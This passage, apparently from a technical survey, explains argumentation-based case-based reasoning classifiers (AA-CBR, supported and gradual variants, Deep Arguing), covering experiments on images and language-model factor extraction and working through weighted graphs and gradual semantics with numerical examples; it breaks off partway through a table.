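For short reviews from Amazon and the film site IMDb, the developers tried an ordering based on word weights. One review was more exceptional than another if it contained more of the selected words and those words had a larger total weight. The best F1 scores were 79.8% for Amazon and 73.8% for IMDb, compared with 77.0% and 72.5% for decision trees on the same features. But under this ordering, a long favourable review can attack a short unfavourable one that shares no words with it. Cocarascu and colleagues call the longer review more informative, which is different from being an exception to the shorter one.

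### Recognising the objects in an image

*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* takes images as input. It uses CLEVR-Hans, a dataset of computer-generated scenes in which rules about the objects define the classes. For example, every image in one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder. In the training images of that class, all the large cubes are grey, but in the test images they can have any colour. A classifier that relies on grey therefore does worse on the test images.

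The first stage is slot attention, a neural-network method for separating a scene into objects. A network produces a list of numbers for each region of the image. The method then divides each region's contribution among a fixed number of "slots", which start as random lists of numbers, so a region assigned mostly to one slot contributes little to the others. It updates each slot from the regions assigned to it and repeats the process several times. Ideally, each slot ends up describing one object.

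Further small networks predict the properties of each object, such as its shape, size, material and colour. Training minimises

reconstruction error + *α* × property error

where *α* sets the balance between the two. The reconstruction error measures how well the slots reproduce the image, and the property error compares the predicted properties with labels for the objects in the training images. The slots have no fixed order, so the program pairs them with the labelled objects in the way that gives the smallest property error. The class of the image does not enter the calculation.

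The predicted properties still need to be turned into features that AA-CBR can compare. A class might require a small metal cube and a small sphere of any material. Material matters for the cube but not for the sphere, so keeping or deleting it for every object would not work. The team therefore built combined features, such as "small metal cube" and "small sphere", and selected among them. The number of possible combinations grows very quickly as objects gain properties.

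A set of features also cannot distinguish one cube from two. The team added a counting order, in which a case is more exceptional than another if it has at least as many of every feature and more of at least one. For example, an image with two cubes and a large cylinder is more exceptional than an image with only two cubes.

AA-CBR handles only two outcomes, so the team chained several graphs in a one-versus-rest scheme. For three classes, the first graph separates class 2 from the rest, and the second separates class 1 from class 0. Six classes need five graphs. If an early graph wrongly assigns an image to its class, the later graphs never receive that image and cannot correct the mistake.

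The team also had to shrink the casebase, because the time to build a graph can grow with the cube of the number of cases. They grouped similar cases with *k*-means clustering and used the cluster centres as the casebase, with 900 centres in the first three-class graph and 500 in the second. In some graphs, they also removed centres for which the network's confidence was low. A cluster centre is an average, so an argument in the graph may not match any single training image.

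The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs. The seven-class dataset has six classes here because the team left out one that depends on the relative positions of objects.

| Classifier | Three classes | Six classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, a standard image network | 48.7% | 29.4% |
| Slot attention with a small neural network | 53.0% | 58.3% |
| OC-NAL, slot attention with learned argumentation rules | 68.8% | 15.8% |
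| Slot attention with AA-CBR | 75.1% | 62.9% |
| NS-CL, slot attention with a larger neural reasoner | 82.4% | 91.3% |

The case-based version came second on both datasets. On three classes, its accuracy was 75.6% on the validation images, which share the misleading colours of the training data, and 75.1% on the test images. NS-CL fell from 98.9% to 82.4%. The team takes this stability as a sign that argumentation helps the classifier learn more general rules. But selecting combined features that omit colour could have the same effect, and NS-CL was still more accurate on the test images.

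OC-NAL learned from only ten examples per class, so the comparison with it partly reflects how much data each method could handle. The advantage over slot attention with a small network was clear on three classes but only about five points on six classes, where the small network was slightly ahead on the validation images.

The team also removed parts of the system one at a time on the three-class data. Accuracy fell from 75.1% to 54.7% without the combined features, and to 68.0% without the confidence filter. In this system, a case that supports another also joins in its attacks. Removing these supports lowered accuracy only to 74.3%, well within the variation between runs. Most of the improvement therefore came from choosing what to compare.

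*Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* suggests that NS-CL may have done better than AA-CBR because its parts are trained together. But NS-CL also used the full training set, while AA-CBR used only cluster centres, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

### Asking a language model to compare cases

Legal and financial cases often exist only as text, and listing the features of every past case takes a lot of work. In *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases*, Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues (2025) leave the past cases as text and list features, which they call factors, only for the new case. For each past case, a language model first checks whether the new case's factors cover everything in the description. If it outputs yes, a second prompt has it list which of those factors appear in the text. AA-CBR then builds a graph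 from the extracted factors, using the subset order. The party with the new case never receives the text of the past cases, which could help keep them private.

The experiment used invented credit-card applications and ten factors, such as a stable employment history or a limited credit history. A language model wrote a short description for almost every combination of factors. Each of the 50 test sets had ten past cases and five new ones. The past outcomes were random, except that applications with only favourable factors were approved and those with only unfavourable ones were rejected. The correct answer was whatever AA-CBR would predict from the true factors, so accuracy measures agreement with AA-CBR, not whether a credit decision was sensible.

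The comparison method was a single prompt containing all the cases and a request for the outcome. The results below are for GPT-4o. Each cell gives accuracy with rejection as the default, then with approval.

| Factors in the new case | Past cases that should apply | Language model with AA-CBR | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.25% | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.60 |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
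| 8 | 25% | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.62 |
| 9 | 50% | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.36 / 0.60 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.80 |

Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite showed a similar pattern. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that symbolic reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. The second column suggests a less favourable explanation, which is that the models were biased towards "yes". That is always the right answer to the first question when a new case has all ten factors, because such a case covers every past case. With six factors, only about one past case in sixteen should apply. In roughly half of the six-factor problems no past case applies, so a program that always returned the default would have beaten the method.

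A wrong "yes" is especially harmful because the second prompt offers only the new applicant's factors. Suppose a past applicant had a stable job, a limited credit history and an insufficient income, and the new applicant has only the first two. The past case should not apply. If the model outputs "yes" anyway, the second prompt leaves out "insufficient income" and the past case looks like a perfect match. Even when a past case did apply, the models extracted its factors correctly only about 80% of the time. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, but AA-CBR cannot detect them.

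### Errors that do not correct the ordering

If the image classifier makes a mistake because its combined features leave out a property that defines the class, that mistake is evidence against the ordering, but the method doesn't use it to change how the cases compare. The slot network has already been trained, without using the classes. ANNA's autoencoder was trained without labels, a clinician's ranking changes only when the clinician revises it, and the language model receives no feedback from the graph. The decision tree uses the labels, but it chooses its thresholds to separate the classes in its own branches, before the case graph exists.

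Developers can still use accuracy to choose between complete configurations. The slot-attention team ran a random search over the order of the classes, the default outcomes, the set and counting orders and the number of cluster centres. Paulino-Passos and Toni chose the size of the tree in a similar way. Developers can reject a poor ordering with such a search, but each attempt gives them only one score, which does not show which two cases the ordering compares wrongly.

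Finer corrections are difficult in the attack-only graph because a small change to a threshold usually leaves every prediction unchanged, but occasionally reverses an attack and perhaps the outcome. Gradual AA-CBR uses numerical strengths, so a classification error can lead to small adjustments in how the cases compare.

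## Building the weighted graph of cases

Supports between cases were first a remedy for a fault in the attack-only graph, where some cases can never affect a prediction.

### Cases that cannot affect the outcome

*Supported Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning* illustrates the fault with a rough assessment of diet. A new patient eats five fruits a day, exceeds the recommended calories, drinks at least eight cups of water a day and often eats high-fat food. The outcome + means a healthy diet, − means an unhealthy one, and the default is −. There are four past patients:

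- C1: fruit (+)
- C2: fruit, excess calories and water (+)
- C3: fruit and excess calories (−)
- C4: fruit, excess calories and high-fat food (−)

All four cases apply to the new patient. C1 attacks the default argument, C3 attacks C1, and C2 attacks C3. C4 attacks nothing. It would attack C1, but C3 lies between them and has the same outcome as C4, so minimality blocks the attack. C4 cannot attack C2 because the patient in C4 did not drink the water, and it cannot attack C3 or the default argument because it has the same outcome as both. The program accepts C2, which defends C1, and C1 defeats the default argument, so the prediction is +.

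A case like C4, from which no chain of attacks leads to the default argument, is called a "spike". The name comes from *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)*, which also proves that removing a spike from the attack-only graph never changes a prediction. cAA-CBR would not store C4, because its graph would already predict − for such a patient. C2 and C4 are the new patient's two nearest cases, but only C2 has any influence.

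Supported AA-CBR keeps C4 and uses it in the prediction. One case supports another if they have the same outcome, the supporter is more exceptional, and no case of either outcome lies between them. C4 therefore supports C3. The program then adds an attack wherever a case supports an attacker, directly or through a chain of supports, so that the supporter also attacks the attacker's target. Since C4 supports C3 and C3 attacks C1, C4 now attacks C1. The program computes the grounded extension as before. Nothing attacks C4, so the program rejects C1 and accepts the default argument, and the prediction changes to −.

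In this example, the support restores the attack on C1 that minimality had blocked. This attack comes through C3, and it stands even though C2 still defeats C3.

Dropping minimality altogether would give a different result. C4 would attack C1, but C2 would also attack the default argument directly. No case could counter that attack, so the prediction would stay +.

The example shows that C4 now counts toward the prediction, but not that the new prediction is better. The paper calls the new prediction desirable because the casebase contains more evidence for it. But two past patients had healthy diets and two had unhealthy ones, so only the default breaks the tie.

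### Why every case has a path

The paper's theorem states that if the default argument is the least exceptional, a chain of attacks and supports leads from every case to it.

To see why, take any case and look at all the arguments that are less exceptional than it. There is at least one, the default argument. Choose one of the most exceptional among them, so that nothing lies between it and the original case. Minimality then cannot block a relation between the two. If their outcomes differ, the original case attacks the chosen argument, and if they agree, it supports it. Now repeat the step from the chosen argument. Each step leads to a less exceptional argument and there are finitely many of them, so the chain has to end at the default argument. (A case with no features and the opposite outcome is as unexceptional as the default argument, but attacks it directly.)

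A case with a path to the default argument may still have no influence on predictions. Suppose the casebase contains only C1 and the case of another healthy patient, who ate the fruit and drank the water. This second case supports C1, so it has a path to the default argument. But whenever the second case applies, C1 also applies and already defeats the default argument, so deleting the second case would not change any prediction.

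The same pair of cases exposes a problem in the definition. Supported AA-CBR also adds "secondary" attacks, in which an argument that attacks a supporter also attacks the case it supports. If a new patient eats the fruit but does not drink the water, the new case attacks the fruit-and-water case as irrelevant. Under a literal reading of the definition, it then also attacks C1, so the program predicts an unhealthy diet for somebody with the same features as a healthy past patient. The program avoids this if it deletes irrelevant cases before it adds the secondary attacks. This is probably the intended order, since the paper describes an irrelevance attack as equivalent to removing the case.

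There is little evidence that these supports improve accuracy. *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation* used a random search to decide whether each graph should include them, and only one of the seven graphs ended up with them. Removing them from that graph barely changed the system's accuracy.

### Arguments, base scores and signed weights

After the program turns supports into attacks, an argument is still either accepted or not. The weighted methods instead use a QBAF to give each argument a degree of strength. *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks* (Potyka, 2020) gives the example of an investor deciding whether to buy or sell a company's shares. One expert recommends selling, and two others dispute that expert's premises and recommend buying. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1. The arguments for buying and selling also attack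 each other, so confidence in one reduces confidence in the other.

A basic QBAF lists attacks and supports separately. The edge-weighted version has one set of edges, each with a numerical weight. A negative weight means attack, a positive weight means support, and a weight of zero is the same as no edge. Potyka notes that combining attacks and supports in this way suits rules that add up the effects on an argument, but may not suit others. Gradual AA-CBR and Deep Arguing both use rules that add up effects, and both keep all weights between −1 and 1.

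Their graphs contain the following arguments:

- Every case in the casebase argues for its own label.
- Each class has a target argument. The predicted class is the one whose target has the greatest final strength.
- The new case has no label and can only attack.

All the targets have the same characterisation. The base score depends only on the characterisation, so the targets have the same base score and no class starts with an advantage.

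The edge weights depend on *e*(*i*, *j*), the degree to which argument *i* is more exceptional than argument *j*. This degree ranges from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). In the attack-only method, it could only be 0 or 1.

Minimality becomes a matter of degree too. An argument *k* lies between *i* and *j* to the extent that *i* is more exceptional than *k* and *k* is more exceptional than *j*. Deep Arguing measures this by the smaller of the two values, min(*e*(*i*, *k*), *e*(*k*, *j*)). Let *M* be the largest such value among the intermediate arguments that count. The size of the weight from *i* to *j* is then

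min(*e*(*i*, *j*), 1 − *M*)

The weight is negative if *i* and *j* have different labels and positive if they have the same one. For a given exceptionality, its magnitude is greatest when nothing lies between them (*M* = 0), and it is 0 when there is a full intermediate (*M* = 1).

The new case, *N*, attacks each labelled argument *j* with weight *e*(*N*, *j*) − 1. The attack vanishes if *N* is fully more exceptional than *j*, and has its full weight of −1 if *N* is not more exceptional at all. (The Deep Arguing paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but its definition requires a negative weight.)

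### Which intermediate cases count

For an attack, only intermediate cases with the attacker's label count, whereas all intermediate cases count for a support. In Deep Arguing, Gould and Toni explain the difference with three cases, here called top, middle and bottom in decreasing order of exceptionality.

Suppose the top case has a different label from the bottom one and could attack it. If the middle case has the same label as the top one, it is the closer exception and can attack the bottom case itself, so an attack from the top case would be redundant. If the middle case has the same label as the bottom one, the top case is an exception to both and should attack both, because letting the middle case block the attack on the bottom one would leave out a real conflict.

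Now suppose the top and bottom cases have the same label. If the middle case shares it, the bottom case already has a supporter. If the middle case has a different label, it attacks the bottom case, and the top case attacks the middle one. The top case already defends the bottom one this way, so Gould and Toni regard a direct support from the top case as redundant. They describe the result as giving attacks priority over supports.

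The prediction in the diet example also depends on which cases can block a support. C2 and C1 are both healthy, and C3, which is unhealthy, lies between them. If only cases with the supporter's label could block a support, C2 would support C1 and therefore attack the default argument. No case could counter that attack, so the prediction would return to +.

Redundancy is a weaker reason for the rule in a weighted graph, because supports from two cases can add up and removing one discards evidence. Defence cannot fully replace the lost support, because it cannot raise an argument above its base score. The rule makes more sense as a preference for a sparser graph, where conflicts are easier to see.

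### A worked example

Take two classes, P and Q, and three cases. Cases A and C have label P, and case B has label Q. The exceptionality values are:

- *e*(B, A) = 0.8
- *e*(C, B) = 0.6
- *e*(C, A) = 0.9
- *e* = 1 for every case over both targets

All values in the reverse direction are 0, so A is the most ordinary of the three cases, B is an exception to A, and C is an exception to both. The values in the table follow Deep Arguing's rule with an exact minimum.

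| From | To | Exceptionality | *M* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | target P | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A | target Q | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | target P | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| B | target Q | 1 | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| B | A | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| C | B | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| C | A | 0.9 | 0.6 | +0.4 |
| C | target P | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 |
| C | target Q | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |

Only cases with C's label can weaken the attack from C to B. A has that label, but it is less exceptional than B, so it does not lie between B and C. *M* is therefore 0, and the weight is −min(0.6, 1) = −0.6.

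The relation between C and A is a support, so B counts even though its label differs. B lies between them to the degree min(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6. The weight is min(0.9, 1 − 0.6) = +0.4, which is less than half the exceptionality value.

Labels affect the weights of B's relations with the two targets. A lies between B and target Q to the degree min(0.8, 1) = 0.8, which reduces the weight of B's support for Q to min(1, 1 − 0.8) = +0.2. A also lies between B and target P, but it does not count there because it does not have B's label, so B's attack on P keeps its full weight of −1. B is the only case for Q, and its direct effect is five times as large against P as in favour of Q.

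C has little direct effect on either target. The intermediate case for its attack on Q is A, with the value min(0.9, 1) = 0.9, which leaves a weight of −min(1, 0.1) = −0.1. The intermediate cases for its support of P are A and B, with values of 0.9 and 0.6. The larger value determines the weight, which is +0.1. C acts mainly through the other cases, by attacking B and supporting A.

In practice, Deep Arguing replaces the exact minimum over the intermediate arguments with a smooth approximation, which is easier to train:

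−*t* log(exp(−*a*₁/*t*) + … + exp(−*a*ₙ/*t*))

Here *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the values 1 − min(*e*(*i*, *k*), *e*(*k*, *j*)), one for each argument *k* that counts, and *t* is a small constant, 0.025 in the experiments. The result is equal to the true minimum or slightly below it. For the support from A to target P, the formula includes all five labelled arguments, each with the value 1, so the weight is 1 − 0.025 × log 5, or about 0.96, instead of 1. This gap grows slowly with the number of arguments.

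### One learned number per case

In the worked example, the exceptionality values were given, but a real classifier has to compute them from the characterisations. Gradual AA-CBR and Deep Arguing differ most in how they do this.

In Gradual AA-CBR, Gould and Toni give each case a single score, a weighted sum of its features:

*h*(*x*) = *θ*₁*x*₁ + … + *θ*ₙ*x*ₙ

Training adjusts the feature weights *θ*. To compare two cases, the program multiplies the difference between their scores by a constant *T* and applies the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The result, *v*, is 0.5 when the scores are equal and greater than 0.5 when the first case has the higher score. Swapping the two cases gives 1 − *v*.

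The method then assigns *v*² to one case being strictly more exceptional than another, and *v*(1 − *v*) to the two being equally exceptional. A support uses only the first value. An attack uses the sum of both, because cases at the same level are supposed to attack each other. For example, before minimality is applied, *v* = 0.8 gives a support of 0.64 and an attack of −(0.64 + 0.16) = −0.8.

For minimality, Gradual AA-CBR uses products where Deep Arguing uses minimums. It multiplies the strict part by 1 − *e*(*i*, *k*) × *e*(*k*, *j*) for every intermediate argument *k* that counts, where *e* now means strict exceptionality. With the worked example's values, the support from C to A would be 0.9 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 0.468, slightly more than under the minimum rule. The support from C to target P would be (1 − 0.9) × (1 − 0.6) = 0.04 instead of 0.1, because each additional intermediate reduces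 the product.

Since the sigmoid never returns exactly 0, every pair of cases starts with an edge in both directions. The program removes these two-way loops by keeping only the edge with the larger weight. The definition allows equally exceptional cases to attack each other, but this step always deletes one of the two attacks.

This step can also keep the wrong edge. Suppose that *v* is 0.6 for one case over another with the same label, and that 20 other cases have scores halfway between them. Counting only those 20 in the product, the support from the more exceptional case shrinks from 0.36 to about 0.05, while the support in the other direction shrinks from 0.16 to about 0.07. The program keeps the second edge, so the less exceptional case supports the more exceptional one. Gradual AA-CBR uses all the training data as its casebase, so it is plausible that many cases would have scores between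 those of two others.

Because each case has a single exceptionality score, *h*(*x*), any two cases can be compared, whereas the subset order of AA-CBR left many pairs uncompared. The base score of a case is the sigmoid of *h*(*x*) multiplied by a learned constant, so the order of the cases by base score is either the same as their order by exceptionality or exactly the reverse. A case therefore cannot be more important than both a more exceptional case and a less exceptional one.

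A new case also affects the graph only through its score. Two irises with the same score receive the same prediction, however different their petals and sepals are. Even a graph with hundreds of arguments therefore only divides the range of scores into intervals and assigns a class to each. That may be enough for simple datasets, but it is a severe restriction for photographs.

### Comparing many features at once

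In Deep Arguing, a neural network turns each characterisation into a list of *d* numbers. The program compares two cases number by number. Each comparison passes through a sigmoid, rescaled so that it runs from −1 to 1, and the program averages the results. If the average is negative, it becomes 0:

*e*(*i*, *j*) = max(0, average of [2 × sigmoid(*α*(*f*ₗ(*i*) − *f*ₗ(*j*))) − 1])

where *f*ₗ is the *l*-th number in the list and *α* controls how sharply the comparison reacts to small differences. For CIFAR-10, *d* is 64 and *α* is 1,000, so nearly every comparison gives almost exactly 1 or −1. If one photograph has the higher number in 40 places and the lower in 24, its exceptionality over the other is about (40 − 24)/64 = 0.25. In the other direction the average is −0.25, which becomes 0.

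At most one case in a pair can therefore be more exceptional than the other, and the program has no two-way edges to delete. A separate part of the network computes the base scores, so a case can be exceptional without having a high base score.

Longer loops remain possible. For example, three cases with the lists (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 2) form a loop when *α* is large. The second list is higher than the first in two of the three places, the third is higher than the second in two, and the first is higher than the third in two, so each case is more exceptional than one of the others by 1/3. This could not happen with a single score, because its comparisons always follow one order. In a graph with loops, the strengths may never settle, so Gould and Toni discourage loops during training.

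The one-way comparison has the odd effect that a new case attacks an identical stored case as irrelevant. Two identical photographs, for example, have an exceptionality of 0 in both directions, so the attack has the full weight of −1. The weight would be −0.5 in Gradual AA-CBR, and there would be no attack in the attack-only method. Deep Arguing treats a stored case as fully relevant only if the new case is clearly more exceptional, so it may suppress the closest match in the casebase.

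### Placing the targets below every case

The worked example assumed that every case is fully more exceptional than both targets. Gould and Toni require this in Gradual AA-CBR. For every possible input *x*, comparing *x* with a target must give 1, and comparing the target with *x* must give 0. The targets then cannot attack or support anything, and all chains of argument lead towards them.

Placing the targets at the mean of the training data cannot make them less exceptional than every training case under Gould and Toni's scoring function, although they write that it does. The score is a weighted sum, so the score of the average case equals the average of the scores. Unless all the scores are equal, some cases score below that average, and the program treats the targets as more exceptional than those cases. If all the scores are equal, every comparison gives 0.5.

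For example, suppose three cases have scores of 1, 2 and 6, and the targets have a score of 3, above two of the three cases. With *T* = 0.05, the value used in the experiments, comparing the lowest case with a target gives about 0.475 instead of 1, and the reverse gives 0.525 instead of 0. Comparing even the highest case with a target gives only about 0.54. The targets can therefore attack and support cases with low scores, which the requirement was meant to prevent. The classifier may still be accurate, but a reader of its graph cannot assume that every chain leads towards the targets. Setting these comparisons to 1 and 0 by rule would have prevented this.

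Deep Arguing also places the targets at the mean, this time of the casebase, but its network does not have to compute a weighted sum. One of its numbers could be the squared distance from the mean, which is 0 for the targets and positive for every case that is not exactly average. A penalty during training pushes the network towards placing every case in the casebase fully above the targets, but some may still not be. The penalty does not cover new cases. A new case that is not fully above the targets attacks them, but with the same weight for each, since they all share one characterisation.

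This arrangement changes what an exception is. In AA-CBR, an exception shares all the features of the case it attacks. In Deep Arguing, Gould and Toni describe the learned ordering as reflecting how far a case deviates from the centre of the dataset. Two cases can deviate in different ways, so an edge between them does not by itself mean that they have anything in common.

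## From a new case to a predicted class

To classify a new case, the program adds it to the graph, computes the final strength of every argument and returns the class whose target argument is strongest. The stored cases, their base scores and the edges between them are the same for every input, so two inputs can receive different predictions only if they weaken different arguments or weaken the same ones by different amounts.

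### How the new case weakens stored cases

An irrelevance attack removes a stored case completely in AA-CBR, but in the weighted methods it subtracts from the case's strength. The weight of the attack ranges from 0, when the stored case fully applies, to −1, when it does not apply at all. The program multiplies this weight by the strength of the new case. Nothing attacks or supports the new case, so its strength always equals its base score, which the program computes from the characterisation as it does for a stored case. For example, if the weight is −0.5 and the new case has a base score of 0.9, the stored case loses 0.45.

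Gould and Toni derive these weights from the same exceptionality comparison that orders the stored cases. They worry that a separately trained relevance function might learn to produce attacks only on the target arguments and none on the casebase. This risk is limited anyway, because the new case attacks all the targets equally.

### Computing the strengths

Both weighted methods use a version of the gradual semantics that Potyka based on neural networks. Every argument starts at its base score. In each round, the program updates every argument *i* from the strengths of the previous round:

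new strength of *i* = max(0, base score of *i* + sum of [weight from *j* to *i* × strength of *j*])

The sum covers every argument *j* that attacks or supports *i*, and any total below zero becomes 0. The program adds the original base score in every round. If the strengths settle, the settled values are the final strengths.

A node in an ordinary neural network also adds up weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a simple function to the total. The cutoff at zero, called ReLU, is one of the most common choices for that function. The nodes in these graphs stand for training cases, the new case and the classes, whereas the inner nodes of a neural network usually have no obvious meaning.

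In the worked example, cases A and C have label P, and case B has label Q. Suppose that the base scores are 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.5 for both targets. The new case has a base score of 1. A and B fully apply to it and C does not apply at all, so its only attack is on C, with weight −1. This graph has no cycles, so each argument can be computed once, after everything that acts on it:

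- C: 0.8 − 1 × 1 = −0.2, which becomes 0
- B: 0.6 − 0.6 × 0 = 0.6
- A: 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.22
- target P: 0.5 + 1 × 0.22 − 1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.12
- target Q: 0.5 − 1 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 0.6 − 0.1 × 0 = 0.40

The prediction is Q. With C silenced, B keeps its full strength, and it attacks both A and target P.

If C also applied to the new case, it would keep its strength of 0.8. B would fall to 0.12 and A would rise to 0.92. Target P would then win by 1.38 to 0. C's direct support accounts for only 0.08 of the increase in P. Another 0.48 comes from the weakening of B's attack on P, and 0.70 comes through A, which C supports and defends against B.

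Both predictions match what AA-CBR's nearest-case rule would give. B is the most exceptional case that applies to the first input, and C is the most exceptional one that applies to the second. But the rule is no longer guaranteed to hold. If B had a base score of 0.3 instead of 0.6, P would win the first contest by 0.66 to 0.10, although B would still be the nearest case. Training can therefore make the classifier discount an unreliable exception, which AA-CBR cannot do. However, a user can no longer predict the outcome by finding the nearest case.

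### Cases that are irrelevant but not silent

An irrelevance attack can also leave its target with some strength. Suppose the new case in the first contest has a base score of 0.5 instead of 1. It still attacks C with the full weight of −1, but C now loses only 0.5 and keeps a strength of 0.3. B falls to 0.42, A rises to 0.48, and P wins by 0.59 to 0.07. The prediction switches from P to Q when the new case's base score reaches about 0.70.

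This is hard to justify, because C is just as irrelevant as before. A base score is supposed to measure how much an argument matters, which makes sense for a stored case. But a low base score for a new case lets cases that do not apply to it still take part in the decision. Fixing the new case's base score at 1 would avoid this. The problem does not arise in the CIFAR-10 graph that Gould and Toni show for Deep Arguing, because every argument there has a base score of 1.

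Supports can offset an irrelevance attack too, because both enter the same sum. If other cases gave C a combined support of 0.4 in the original contest, C would end with 0.8 − 1 + 0.4 = 0.2. Ignoring other effects of those cases, P would win 0.44 to 0.18. In AA-CBR, by contrast, no argument can defend a case that the new case attacks.

Both weighted methods also attack a stored case that is identical to the new one, with weight −0.5 in Gradual AA-CBR and −1 in Deep Arguing. Gould and Toni do not discuss the effect on strengths, but it follows from their definitions. Identical characterisations have identical base scores, so a stored case that nothing else acts on keeps half of its base score in Gradual AA-CBR and none in Deep Arguing.

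Removing the influence of an identical stored case helps during training, when the stored cases also serve as inputs, because the classifier can't get the answer right simply by repeating the stored label. After training, however, an exact match is usually the best evidence available.

### Why the strengths are not probabilities

Both papers describe final strengths as numbers between 0 and 1, but the update rule does not cap them at 1. Target P reached 1.38 in the example above. A case with a base score of 1 and ten full supporters, each with a strength of 1, would reach 11. This again follows from the definitions, although Gould and Toni do not mention it.

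A strength of 0.40 for Q therefore does not mean that Q has a 40% chance of being correct, and the strengths of the classes need not sum to 1. Softmax, a standard function that turns scores into positive shares that sum to 1, would give Q 57% and P 43%. Even these shares could be trusted as probabilities only if someone had checked them against how often such predictions are right. Gould and Toni suggest that the strengths in Gradual AA-CBR let users calibrate their trust in a prediction, but this would require the same check.

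The lack of an upper limit also affects the other arguments. A stored case with a strength of 2 has twice the effect that its edge weights alone would give it. Nothing supports the new case, so it cannot gain strength this way, and its attack can never remove more than 1. That may not be enough to reduce the strength of a case with many supporters to zero.

The cutoff discards information at the lower end. If the new case in the first contest also attacked both targets with weight −0.5, the totals would be −0.38 for P and −0.10 for Q. Both would become 0, so the rule for choosing the strongest target would not determine which class to predict.

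### Other gradual semantics

Researchers have proposed many other rules. Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018), in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*, showed that most of them have one part that combines the strengths of the attackers and supporters and another that uses the result to adjust the base score. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) lists DF-QuAD, Euler-based and quadratic energy as well-known examples.

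The rules can give considerably different results. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* compares them on a small debate about AI and jobs. The main argument, that the effect on employment is uncertain, has a base score of 0.5, one attacker with strength 0.9, and two supporters with strengths 0.1 and 0.2. The table also includes the version with a cutoff at zero, treating every edge weight as 1 or −1.

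| Gradual semantics | How it combines attackers and supporters | Strength of the main argument | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler-based | Sum | 0.41 | Strength cannot fall below the square of the base score |
| Quadratic energy | Sum | 0.37 | Attacks can bring strength close to 0 but not to 0 |
| Potyka's original version | Sum | 0.35 | Base scores of exactly 0 or 1 never change |
| DF-QuAD | Products | 0.19 | An attacker and a supporter with strength 1 cancel the effect of all the others |
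| Version with a cutoff at zero | Sum | 0 | Strength has no upper limit |

The paper prints 0.62 for Potyka's version, but the formula it gives yields 0.35.

Gould and Toni chose Potyka's approach for Gradual AA-CBR because it takes edge weights into account and is differentiable, so one can calculate during training how a small change in a weight would affect the result. These are good reasons, but they would also support choosing quadratic energy, which is differentiable and could include edge weights in its sum in the same way.

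They also changed the rule. Potyka used the logistic function, which keeps every strength between 0 and 1:

new strength of *i* = logistic(ln[*b*/(1 − *b*)] + sum of [weight from *j* to *i* × strength of *j*])

Here *b* is the base score of *i*, and logistic(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Potyka mentions that other functions, including ReLU, would work in principle. He also notes that the logistic function can slow training because it is almost flat where its output is near 0 or 1. Gould and Toni used ReLU, following earlier work that interprets neural networks as argument graphs.

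The change matters for irrelevance attacks. In the first contest, the logistic version would leave C with a strength of 0.60 despite the new case's full attack. B would have 0.51 and A 0.66, and P would win by 0.55 to 0.35. The prediction would therefore be reversed for the same graph and new case, because C would still count even though it does not apply.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2018), in *Evaluation of arguments in weighted bipolar graphs*, discuss whether an attack should be able to remove all of an argument's strength. In one example, an argument concludes that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the rule about birds does not apply, and it is reasonable to reject the argument completely. In another example, Paula recommends a restaurant for its Mexican food and Paul replies that the food is much better elsewhere. This is only a difference of opinion, so Paula's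 argument should keep some strength. The two situations cannot be told apart in an abstract graph, so Amgoud and Ben-Naim cautiously suggest that attacks should never reduce a positive strength to zero.

In a graph of cases, the two kinds of attack are easy to tell apart. An irrelevance attack means that the stored case does not apply, as in the objection about penguins. An attack between two stored cases is often closer to the disagreement about restaurants. The cutoff version lets both kinds eliminate their target. A rule that let only the new case do this would fit the reasoning better.

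The cutoff also treats attacks and supports unequally. If an argument has a base score of 0.5, an attack of size 1 lowers it by 0.5, to 0, but a support of size 1 raises it by 1, to 1.5. Under the logistic version, the same attack lowers the strength by 0.23 and the same support raises it by 0.23. Potyka's proofs that the logistic version treats attacks and supports symmetrically therefore do not apply to the cutoff.

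Another objection is that every rule in the table that uses a sum uses only the difference between attackers and supporters, so two attackers and no supporters have the same effect as 102 attackers and 100 supporters of equal strength. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* proposes also taking the total amount of evidence into account. If an argument with a base score of 1 has seven attackers and five supporters, all of full strength, quadratic energy gives it a final strength of 0.2. One of the paper's modified rules gives 0.9, because the evidence is almost evenly balanced. Whether this would help a classifier is an open question, since a small majority among many relevant cases may be informative.

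### Graphs without cycles

If a graph has no cycles, the strengths always settle. Some arguments have no attackers or supporters, so their strengths never change. Arguments that depend only on these settle one round later, and so on along every chain. Potyka (2018), in *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation (Technical Report)*, proves this for a broad class of rules. The same reasoning applies to the version with a cutoff and justifies computing each argument's strength once, in a suitable order, as in the worked example.

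A program that updates all the arguments together needs several rounds to reach the same result. In the first contest, the strengths develop as follows:

| Round | C | B | A | Target P | Target Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
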